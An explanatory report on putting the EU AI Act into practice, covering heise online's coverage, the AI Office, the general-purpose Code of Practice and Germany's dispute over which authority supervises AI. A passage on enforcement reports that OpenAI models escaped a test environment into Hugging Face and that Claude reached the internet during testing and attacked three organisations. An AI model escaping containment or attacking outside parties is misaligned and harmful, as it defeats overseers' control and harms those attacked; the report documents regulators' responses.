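# Stefan Krempl and heise online on putting the EU AI Act into practice, 2024 onward

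## Who Stefan Krempl is, and what the AI Act requires and when

Stefan Krempl, born in 1969, is a German freelance journalist who writes about internet politics and law for the technology news site heise online and other outlets. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply in stages over the following three years. During those years, governments, authorities and companies argued over who should enforce the law, how strictly and how soon, and heise online reported on the arguments.

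KrimDok, the criminology bibliography of the University of Tübingen, has a short record on Krempl. It describes him as a freelance author with a degree in communication (Diplom-Kommunikationswirt, a German qualification) who specialises in political and legal questions about the internet and information technology. The two titles it lists are both about war and the media. *Medien, Internet, Krieg* takes Kosovo as its case, and *Krieg und Internet* has a subtitle about whether there is a way out of propaganda. The record dates from before the AI Act and does not cover his journalism.

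### heise online and the missing bylines

heise online calls itself the leading medium for high-tech news in the German-speaking area on its page for advertisers. It draws on the computer magazines c't and iX, on Technology Review and on the online magazine Telepolis, and its editors publish seven days a week on the IT industry and related politics. It reports 31.6 million visits, over an unstated period, and an audience of 388,000 decision-makers. These figures are meant to sell advertising, but they fit the coverage, which often deals with what companies will have to do.

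Eight heise online reports follow the Act from a hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament, in May 2024 to the Bundestag's vote on the German implementing law in 2026. Krempl may well have written some of them, but the archived copies don't identify the author. Archived copies tend to lose the byline, and these show only lower-case initials at the foot, such as (ds) or (vbr), which on news sites often belong to the editor who handled the text. The copies therefore include no article on the Act signed by Krempl since 2024 and no evidence of his own opinion of the law, so the reporting is credited here to heise online. Training slides by the appliedAI Institute (2025), which the Munich chamber of commerce put online, also cite "HEISE" for news about the Act without naming a writer.

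The reports are short, with stated reading times of two to four minutes, and most start from a single event. heise online's *AI regulation* covers the views of eight experts at the hearing of May 2024 in a four-minute read. It gives a trade association, a trade union, consumer advocates and several academics a few sentences each, without ranking them. heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law* reports the result of a vote held shortly before ten in the evening, then the objections of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the IT association Bitkom, and finally the official cost estimates.

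Other heise pieces report on a published document, so they can be checked against the original. In May 2024, heise online's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act* described a bid by the Data Protection Conference (Datenschutzkonferenz), the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. The article matches the conference's press release (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024) on the main points, with two differences. According to the release, *only* choosing the conference's members would make advice and supervision from a single source possible, whereas heise's English text states that choosing them "will enable" it. The article also omits the conference's demand for adequate resources for whichever authorities got the job, whether or not they belonged to the conference.

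Two months later heise online's *AI Act* reported the support of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the member states' data protection authorities. Its source was the EDPB's statement of 16 July 2024, *Erklärung 3/2024 zur Rolle der Datenschutzbehörden*.

One report draws on more than documents. Germany's economics ministry had announced on LinkedIn that the government had settled who would supervise AI, but had not published the terms. For a second piece headed *AI regulation*, heise online asked the ministry what the agreement contained and printed the answer. This piece also comes closest to a judgement, ending with problems the plan left open, including staffing and a uniform reading of the law across sectors, which it calls nuts that still need cracking. The report on the cabinet's 2026 decision, heise online's *AI Act*, has a single line of comment, that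 the Federal Network Agency is "slowly becoming a super-authority". All other opinions come from the people quoted.

Readers of the English versions need some care. heise translates them with machine assistance and has editors review them, but errors get through. The report on the 2024 hearing has a "Federal Agency for Skydiving Innovations". The body is Sprind, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, in German *Sprunginnovationen*, and *Sprung* means a leap. That slip is harmless because nobody will believe it, which is not true of the others:

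- The report on the EDPB's statement has the board asking that "controllers" supervise AI. In EU data protection law a controller is the company or body that decides how to process personal data, so the word turns the supervised into the supervisors.
- heise online's *AI Regulation*, on a ministers' meeting in Luxembourg that Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* dates to 6 June 2025, describes general-purpose models as "application-specific", which is the opposite.
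- A line under the headline of heise online's *Omnibus AI Act* announces that high-risk systems "will be banned later". The Act does not ban them, and the article itself correctly describes later deadlines for regulating them.
- The report on the Data Protection Conference's bid lists "the exploitation of security gaps" among the banned practices. The ban concerns people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social situation. Holes in software have nothing to do with it.

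### What the Act covers

The AI Act has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes on 144 pages, according to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024). *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a Deutscher Bundestag research paper for members of parliament, traces the law to an EU strategy of 2018 and non-binding ethics guidelines of 2019. A white paper followed in February 2020, and the European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, put forward a draft in April 2021.

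Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, such as a fixed tax calculator.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, the AI Act applies to public and commercial bodies anywhere in the world if they sell an AI system in the EU or if its use affects people there. The Act binds providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name, and deployers, who use one in their work. It exempts private use, research and testing before a system goes on the market, and systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security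 purposes.

The AI Act also leaves other laws in force, and many of the later disputes come from this. The Deutscher Bundestag paper explains that a product may go on the EU market only if it satisfies every EU law that applies to it. The maker of diagnostic software may therefore have to comply with both the Medical Devices Regulation and the AI Act, and with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the software handles personal data. The two older laws already had their own supervisors when the AI Act arrived.

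### Four levels of risk, and a separate track for models

The Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour, with unjustified consequences for them), subliminal manipulation that causes serious harm, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The best-known ban covers only live remote identification in public spaces for law enforcement, and Article 5 lists exceptions to it. heise's report on the cabinet decision describes the ban more broadly, saying that facial recognition in public spaces is generally prohibited, with exceptions for the police. Because Article 5 doesn't extend this ban to private operators, Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv still had to ask for one that did at the 2024 hearing.

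High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is used in a sensitive field listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, access to essential services, policing, border control and the courts. It can also be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before putting the system on the market, they must also carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements.

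Heise's simplified wording is again stricter than the Act. Its report on the omnibus gives the example that an AI may not mark exams entirely on its own. The Act classes exam-marking software as high-risk and requires that people can oversee it, but does not ban automatic marking.

The next tier down carries transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and generated images, sound and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, counts as minimal risk. Article 4 in its original form still required every provider and deployer, whatever the risk class, to make sure staff knew enough about AI to use it properly, so *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a plain-language summary from the university RPTU, is only nearly right in calling the minimal-risk class unregulated.

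General-purpose AI models fit none of these levels, because nobody can say in advance how people will use them. A large language model may be used in a homework helper or in software that screens job applicants. The Act therefore puts duties on the model itself, in Articles 53 to 55, and separately on the systems companies build with it. Providers must document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

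Providers of the largest models have a second tier of duties. According to *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a short guide from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, the tiers depend on computing power. The law presumes a "systemic risk" when training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

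### Who enforces it

The Act divides enforcement the same way. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Market surveillance authorities in the member states supervise most AI systems and can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. Each state must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent testing bodies that some high-risk systems need. A European AI Board of national representatives is meant to ensure that officials in all 27 member states interpret the law the same way.

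A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The Act left each government to decide which national body would hold enforcement powers, and several German authorities wanted them.

### The original timetable

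The staggered start was supposed to give everyone time to prepare. Bans, which needed little preparation, came first, followed by duties that depended on technical standards.

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices; the duty to train staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; rules on governance and most penalties; deadline for states to name their authorities |
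| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses on the Act's list and the transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

A few deadlines were further off. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using. Some lawyers doubted the law's quality before any deadline had passed. *Die KI-Verordnung kommt noch vor der Sommerpause* (Wulf, 2024), an editorial in a German business law journal, asked whether time pressure had reduced the text's quality.

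The August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems was the weak point of the schedule. The easiest way for a company to show that such a system complies is to follow harmonised standards, European technical norms that translate the Act's general demands into specifications. These did not yet exist in May 2024. At the Bundestag hearing, Robert Kilian of the German AI Association urged the standards committees to finish by the summer of 2025 if possible, which would have left companies about a year. The committees missed that date. Heuking (2026), another law firm, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval to a postponement on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the high-risk duties were due. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

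The rules for general-purpose models took effect as scheduled on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them against new models only a year later, and against existing ones only after two years, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). For the first year, nobody could fine providers for breaking the rules. Deloitte Legal's *Second AI Act Milestone as of August 2025* was therefore premature, for these models, in counting enforcement and sanctions among the provisions that became fully applicable on 2 August. To help providers comply, the Commission had published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as the work of independent experts and more than 1,400 stakeholders.

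## The AI Office and the Code of Practice: who signed and who refused

The AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the Commission. The Commission's *European AI Office* page, which dates from May 2026 or later, lists more than 125 staff in six units, plus a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. The regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit are closest to supervision. The other four mostly promote AI, in areas such as robotics and health, so the total overstates the number of supervisors.

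The AI Office struggled to fill posts. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the Office faced informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The safety unit still had no head, and the post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant, although applications had closed in December 2024. By August 2026, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had the adviser post. Britain's AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, and it employed around 250 people by August 2025.

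The Office had planned to hire 35 more people by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. Days before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies. The figures are close, so they may describe the same team. Critics wanted far more staff. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

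### Powers since August 2026, and their first use

The Office's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, goes through them article by article:

| Article | What the Commission, through the AI Office, can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have others evaluate it, and demand access for that purpose |
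| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

An order under Article 93 normally follows a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Providers can face fines for false or misleading answers as well as for breaching their duties. The 2026 amendment to the Act gave the Office a larger role in supervising AI systems.

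A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel dates from November 2025, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

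Before the start date, a Commission official promised providers "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

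Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises the news site Euractiv's account of the requests. The Office asked how developers of the most advanced models prevented theft by people or other AI systems, what access they gave outside evaluators, and whether they acted on the evaluators' advice. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. The Commission named none of them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, said only that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

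In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

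On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. heise online's *EU-Kommission an KI-Firmen* (2026) used the remark as its headline and reported that the Commission had taken first steps after models escaped from test environments. The requests specifically about the escapes came in October, and Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them on the 9th. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient.

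In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

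Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Both breaches happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding the exemption by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is untested, and legal experts had already expressed doubts about it in October. The argument also matters for the Code of Practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and its safety chapter commits them to monitoring such models before release as well as after.

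### How the Code came about and what signing it does

The Code exists because Articles 53 and 55 state duties without saying how to fulfil them. According to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission chose 13 experts to write the Code, and they started in July 2024. The fourth and final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

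The Code included outside testing from its first draft, as The Decoder reported in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. By datenrecht.ch's count, the third draft contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. In April 2025, Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* argued that the draft Code threatened to undermine the Act it was meant to explain. Bitkom, the German IT association, found the final version simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but its *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* still objected to "very extensive but vaguely worded" testing duties ("sehr umfassende, aber vage formulierte Prüfpflichten").

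The final Code has 40 measures in three chapters:

- **Transparency**, for all providers of general-purpose models. They fill in a standard form about each model, pass some of the information to companies that build on it, and keep the rest ready for the AI Office.
- **Copyright**, also for all providers. They collect only lawfully accessible material, stay away from listed piracy sites, respect machine-readable refusals by rights holders, and take steps to stop models from reproducing protected works.
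- **Safety and security**, for models with systemic risk only. Providers write a safety framework, assess risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, decide in advance what level of risk they accept, and report serious incidents.

Which chapters apply to a provider depends mostly on how much computing power was used to train its model. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 arithmetic operations in training to identify a general-purpose model, according to appliedAI's *Your Practical Guide to the EU AI Act and GPAI Guidelines*. The safety chapter applies from 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

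Signing the Code changes how a company can prove that it obeys the law, but its legal obligations stay the same. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* slightly overstates the Code's effect by calling it a presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) is more accurate in warning that the Code is "not a 'safe harbour'".

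heise online got this point right on publication. Its report told readers that the Code binds nobody formally and does not protect a signatory whose measures later turn out to be inadequate. The drafting gets little more than a remark about "intense debate", and most of the space goes to the contents and to German reactions. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom complained there that providers must always be on the lookout for new risks, often without established methods for finding them. The archived copy has no byline. heise's report on Meta, a few days later, is by Dorothee Wiegand, so neither can count as Krempl's.

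### The signatories and the objectors

Twenty-six companies had signed the Code of Practice by 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Transformer counted 27 in mid-September, including Anthropic. Companies may join at any time, so the list may have grown. The more than 180 organisations that the Commission announced in August 2026 had signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

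Dorothee Wiegand, in *Meta opposes the EU's AI plans*, reported that OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft welcomed the Code, "at least officially", as sensible and pragmatic. The caveat is fair, since Mistral signed even though, as Wharton notes, it had joined Airbus and BNP Paribas in asking for a two-year delay to the rules. In *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), the think tank Bruegel argues that take-up was high because the leading developers already run safety checks and can easily fill in forms, and because the copyright commitments are vague enough to leave the AI Office wide discretion.

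Google signed the Code but expressed reservations publicly. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final text came closer to Europe's economic goals, but he remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". Google would have had to comply with the Act even if it had not signed the Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, contained measures that went beyond the Act, and would hold back both advanced models and the European start-ups that want to build on them. Wiegand reports the refusal accurately but is less reliable on the rules. Wiegand writes that the Code calls for excluding copyrighted material from training,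 but signatories commit only to lawful access and respect for opt-outs. Wiegand also dates the labelling duties in Article 50 to August 2025, a year too early, and wrongly presents them as the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Authors, performers, publishers and producers criticised the Code for doing too little to protect their rights. Their *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (News Media Europe, 30 July 2025) covers the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template for summarising training data. It calls the package "a missed opportunity" and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". They argue that lawmakers wrote the copyright duties in Article 53 to help creators enforce their rights, and that the Commission then largely ignored the people those duties were for. For example, developers need to list only the most relevant internet domains they scraped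 in the summary, so a small publisher may never find out whether a model contains its work. Bruegel doesn't dispute this, but defends the omission on efficiency grounds because negotiating a licence with such a publisher can cost more than the licence is worth.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed the safety chapter and left out the other two. This is an odd selection. Article 56(7) says that providers *without* systemic-risk models may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, and Verfassungsblog had wondered before the signing whether the Commission would allow any other choice. xAI took the chapter for the most powerful models and declined the ones meant for everybody. The Commission accepted the signature, but xAI must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

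### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Much of the Code does not go beyond the AI Act. Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation, and an annex to the Act lists what it must contain, from the model's architecture to its energy consumption. The Code provides a form for recording this information. Article 53(1)(c) also requires every provider to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights holders' opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. The Code requires companies to follow robots.txt, a file stating what automated visitors may collect from a website, along with other suitable machine-readable signals. This is more specific than the Act, but the Code was meant to add such detail. Rights holders find robots.txt too crude, though they have not agreed on a replacement.

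The Code's rule on outside evaluators supports Meta's case better. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require outsiders to do any of this. Recital 114, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The Code makes external evaluation the general rule, so a signatory gives up a choice that the Act leaves open. There are good reasons for this stricter rule, since developers have an interest in the results of their own tests, but the legislators did not write it into the Act.

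The other example concerns search engines. Publishers fear that if they opt out of AI training, a company such as Google will also rank them lower in search results or drop them. Bruegel says that the Code instructs developers to prevent this and that the commitment goes beyond EU copyright law. The commitment does go further than Article 53, which covers compliance with opt-outs but not search rankings. But the Code's wording is softer than Bruegel's, since it *encourages* companies with search engines to take appropriate measures.

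Kaplan's objection is valid for some measures, including a substantial one on evaluators. But it is a weak argument against the Code as a whole, because most of what Meta rejected restates duties it has anyway, and the extra commitments bind only companies that accept them. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act or obstructing an inquiry, but not for breaking a promise in the Code that has no basis in the Act.

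### What Meta still has to do

Although Meta did not sign the code, it must still comply with Article 53 for its newer general-purpose models, and by August 2027 for its older Llama models. The open-source exemption can exempt it from providing technical documentation and information for companies that build on a model, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. If a model presents a systemic risk, the exemption no longer applies and Meta must also meet the duties in Article 55.

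For each of these duties, a signatory can point to the relevant measure in the Code, whereas Meta has to design its own method, document it and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. Meta may, for instance, test a powerful model entirely in-house, but it would then have to show without outside confirmation that the tests meet the Act's standard. According to Mätzler's account of the August requests, the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". That suggests the Office will measure Meta's methods against the Code, in which case refusing to sign has gained Meta less freedom than Kaplan's post implied. Euractiv asked Meta in September 2026 whether it had received one of the requests, and got no answer before publication.

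## Which authority should supervise AI in Germany

National authorities supervise most AI systems, and Germany had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. It did so almost a year late, in the KI-MIG, a law that took effect on 29 July 2026 and made the Federal Network Agency the central authority. The data protection authorities had wanted most of the job, and part of their claim is still unresolved.

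### The data protection authorities' case

On 8 May 2024, three months before the Act came into force, the Data Protection Conference proposed that the federal data protection commissioner and the state data protection authorities become Germany's market surveillance authorities, except in fields such as motor vehicles, finance and critical infrastructure. According to heise online, it mainly argued that the Act already gives these authorities roles in policing, elections, border control and the courts. They also enforce the GDPR, so if another body enforced the AI Act, a company selling software to screen job applicants would have to satisfy both that body and a data protection authority. The conference also cited its members' long experience of handling complaints and working with their counterparts in other EU countries.

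Independence is probably the data protection authorities' best argument for supervising AI. German ministries can usually instruct the agencies below them, but EU law forbids anyone to instruct a data protection authority. This matters most when the state uses AI, for instance when the police use facial recognition to search for a suspect. Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou, deputy chair of the European Data Protection Board, cited this "complete independence" when the board backed the German authorities' bid in July 2024.

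The board wanted data protection authorities to supervise AI "in a number of cases", above all in law enforcement, border management, the courts and democratic processes. For other high-risk systems, it only suggested that governments consider appointing them. The heise online headline, that EU data protectionists want "to take control" of the AI rules, overstates this request.

### The case for the Federal Network Agency

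A week after the bid, on 15 May 2024, the Bundestag's digital committee heard experts on the same question. According to heise online, Robert Kilian of the German AI Association wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI and, in the medium term, a new federal authority for all digital matters. He argued that only this would ensure a "uniform supervisory density", meaning equally strict checks across the country. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the Startup Association warned against splitting supervision among several authorities.

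Kilian (2026) set out the argument more fully for a second hearing, in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*. Companies nearly always sell AI across state borders, so a start-up could face different demands for the same product in different states. A federal agency can also offer scarce specialists better pay and more interesting work.

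The agency's supporters could also cite a study from Speyer, which the Bertelsmann Foundation had commissioned. Martini and Botta (2024), in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, compared four existing federal bodies. They advised against a new authority because building one would take too long and weaken supervision in its first years. Their ratings were:

| | Federal Cartel Office | Federal Office for Information Security | Federal data protection commissioner | Federal Network Agency |
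|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely independent | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Experience of promoting innovation | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Works across sectors already | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Experience of product safety | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experience of notification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The commissioner and the Federal Network Agency differ in only two rows, independence and product safety. Martini and Botta recommended the agency if the government wanted to treat AI supervision mainly as product and economic regulation, and they called it essential to strengthen the agency's independence. heise's report on the hearing includes the recommendation but leaves out both conditions.

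They also doubted that the commissioner could offer companies a single contact. The state authorities handle most data protection in the private sector, so a company would still have two supervisors, the commissioner for AI and a state authority for data. The conference's plan would avoid this by giving the state authorities the AI work too, but 17 state authorities would then interpret the Act, making uniform practice harder to achieve.

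### Product safety or fundamental rights

The choice therefore depended partly on what kind of law the AI Act is. Lajla Fetic, an expert on regulation, told the 2024 hearing that either candidate was suitable in general. But because the Act was primarily product safety law, Fetic had doubts about the data protection authorities, except for particular uses such as AI in the justice system. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, said that supervision should not be left to data and consumer protection advocates.

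Many of the harms that the AI Act is meant to prevent differ from those of a faulty machine. Experience with product testing is of limited use in recognising when a hiring program discriminates or a police system leads officers to the wrong person. The Act does borrow methods from product safety, such as the conformity assessment, and even the Data Protection Conference later called it product safety law when that helped its argument for state powers.

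Fetic's division fits the Act best, because the Act normally leaves AI in medical devices to the authorities that already check those devices, but has a special rule on independent supervision for police and courts.

Consumer and civil society groups cared more about how the authority would work than about which authority was chosen. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv asked for a simple complaints procedure without "frustrating ping-pong between authorities", an independent advisory board, and a say for the people affected. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch called for an EU-wide transparency register of high-risk systems.

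### The independent chamber

The coalition of the time also favoured the Federal Network Agency, but it collapsed before it could pass a law. Just before the deadline in 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) complained in *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025) that Germany still had no implementing law. Pinto's *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) found that 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted such a law a week before the deadline.

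A draft from the new digital ministry became public in early September. The 11 September version of BMDS's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2025) gave the agency general responsibility and created an "Independent AI Market Surveillance Chamber" within it. The agency's president and two vice-presidents were to make up the chamber and decide by majority. Nobody could give them instructions, and agency staff working for the chamber would answer only to its members.

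heise online describes the chamber as responsible for high-risk AI systems, which is too broad. The draft gave it only the cases in Article 74(8) of the Act. These are high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for those purposes. For these cases a member state has two options. It can appoint its data protection authorities, or it can appoint another authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. The chamber was Germany's attempt at the second option.

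### Meike Kamp's objection

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, spoke for the state authorities in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2025). Kamp said the draft would lead to "a massive weakening of fundamental rights". Kamp argued that EU law had already given the data protection authorities the task of supervising AI in policing and the courts, so the German parliament could not give it to anyone else. The ministry had justified the chamber partly by saying that these authorities focus mainly on protecting fundamental rights. Kamp thought this focus was exactly why they should have the task.

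The state authorities were by now asking for less than the conference had in 2024. They said that neither they nor the Federal Network Agency needed to be responsible for all market surveillance, and they concentrated on the areas most sensitive for fundamental rights. heise online missed this in February 2026 when it wrote that the data protection officers had claimed "the sole AI supervision", though even the 2024 bid had left some sectors to others.

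Verena Pausder, who chairs the Startup Association, told heise's readers that Germany needed strong, central supervision and called the authorities' position "small-minded". The AI Association also supported the chamber. KI-Bundesverband's *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) describes specialised, independent supervision as a way to give companies legal certainty. Kilian added that police forces and other state users have their own interest in using AI unchecked, so their supervisor needs protection from political pressure. The chamber could provide that protection without the cost of a new authority.

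The full Datenschutzkonferenz, to which the federal commissioner also belongs, set out the legal argument on 10 October in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). It argued that the second option in Article 74(8) exists only to let member states keep a separate independent body for supervising the police's use of data if they already have one. Recital 159 supports this reading, because it mentions powers that the directive has already conferred on the supervisors. The conference also recalled that lawmakers had agreed to let the police use live facial recognition in some cases, but only if suitable authorities supervised it.

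This is a serious argument, but it doesn't fully support Kamp's claim that Germany had no choice. Article 74(8) expressly allows another authority, and the conference itself calls appointing data protection authorities a "possibility" (*Möglichkeit*) that the draft wrongly passes up. The law firm Simmons & Simmons agrees in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) that the wording arguably requires an existing body, but notes that other language versions are more open. Pinto found that some other governments had also left data protection authorities out of their plans, though this doesn't establish that their reading of the Act is right.

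The chamber's independence is a separate and perhaps bigger problem. Its three members run an agency that Martini and Botta rated only partly independent, and the chamber relies on that agency's staff and money. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, doubted that this met the directive's conditions and asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. It warned that the Commission might otherwise fault Germany for breaching EU law. The government replied, in a response printed in Deutscher Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions, but it did not explain why.

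### Federal or state supervision

The other legal dispute was about the German constitution. At the 2024 hearing, David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, said Germany could not combine a central authority with sectoral state authorities, because this would be prohibited "mixed administration" (*Mischverwaltung*). The constitution generally requires federal and state authorities to do their work separately, so that citizens can tell who is responsible for a decision.

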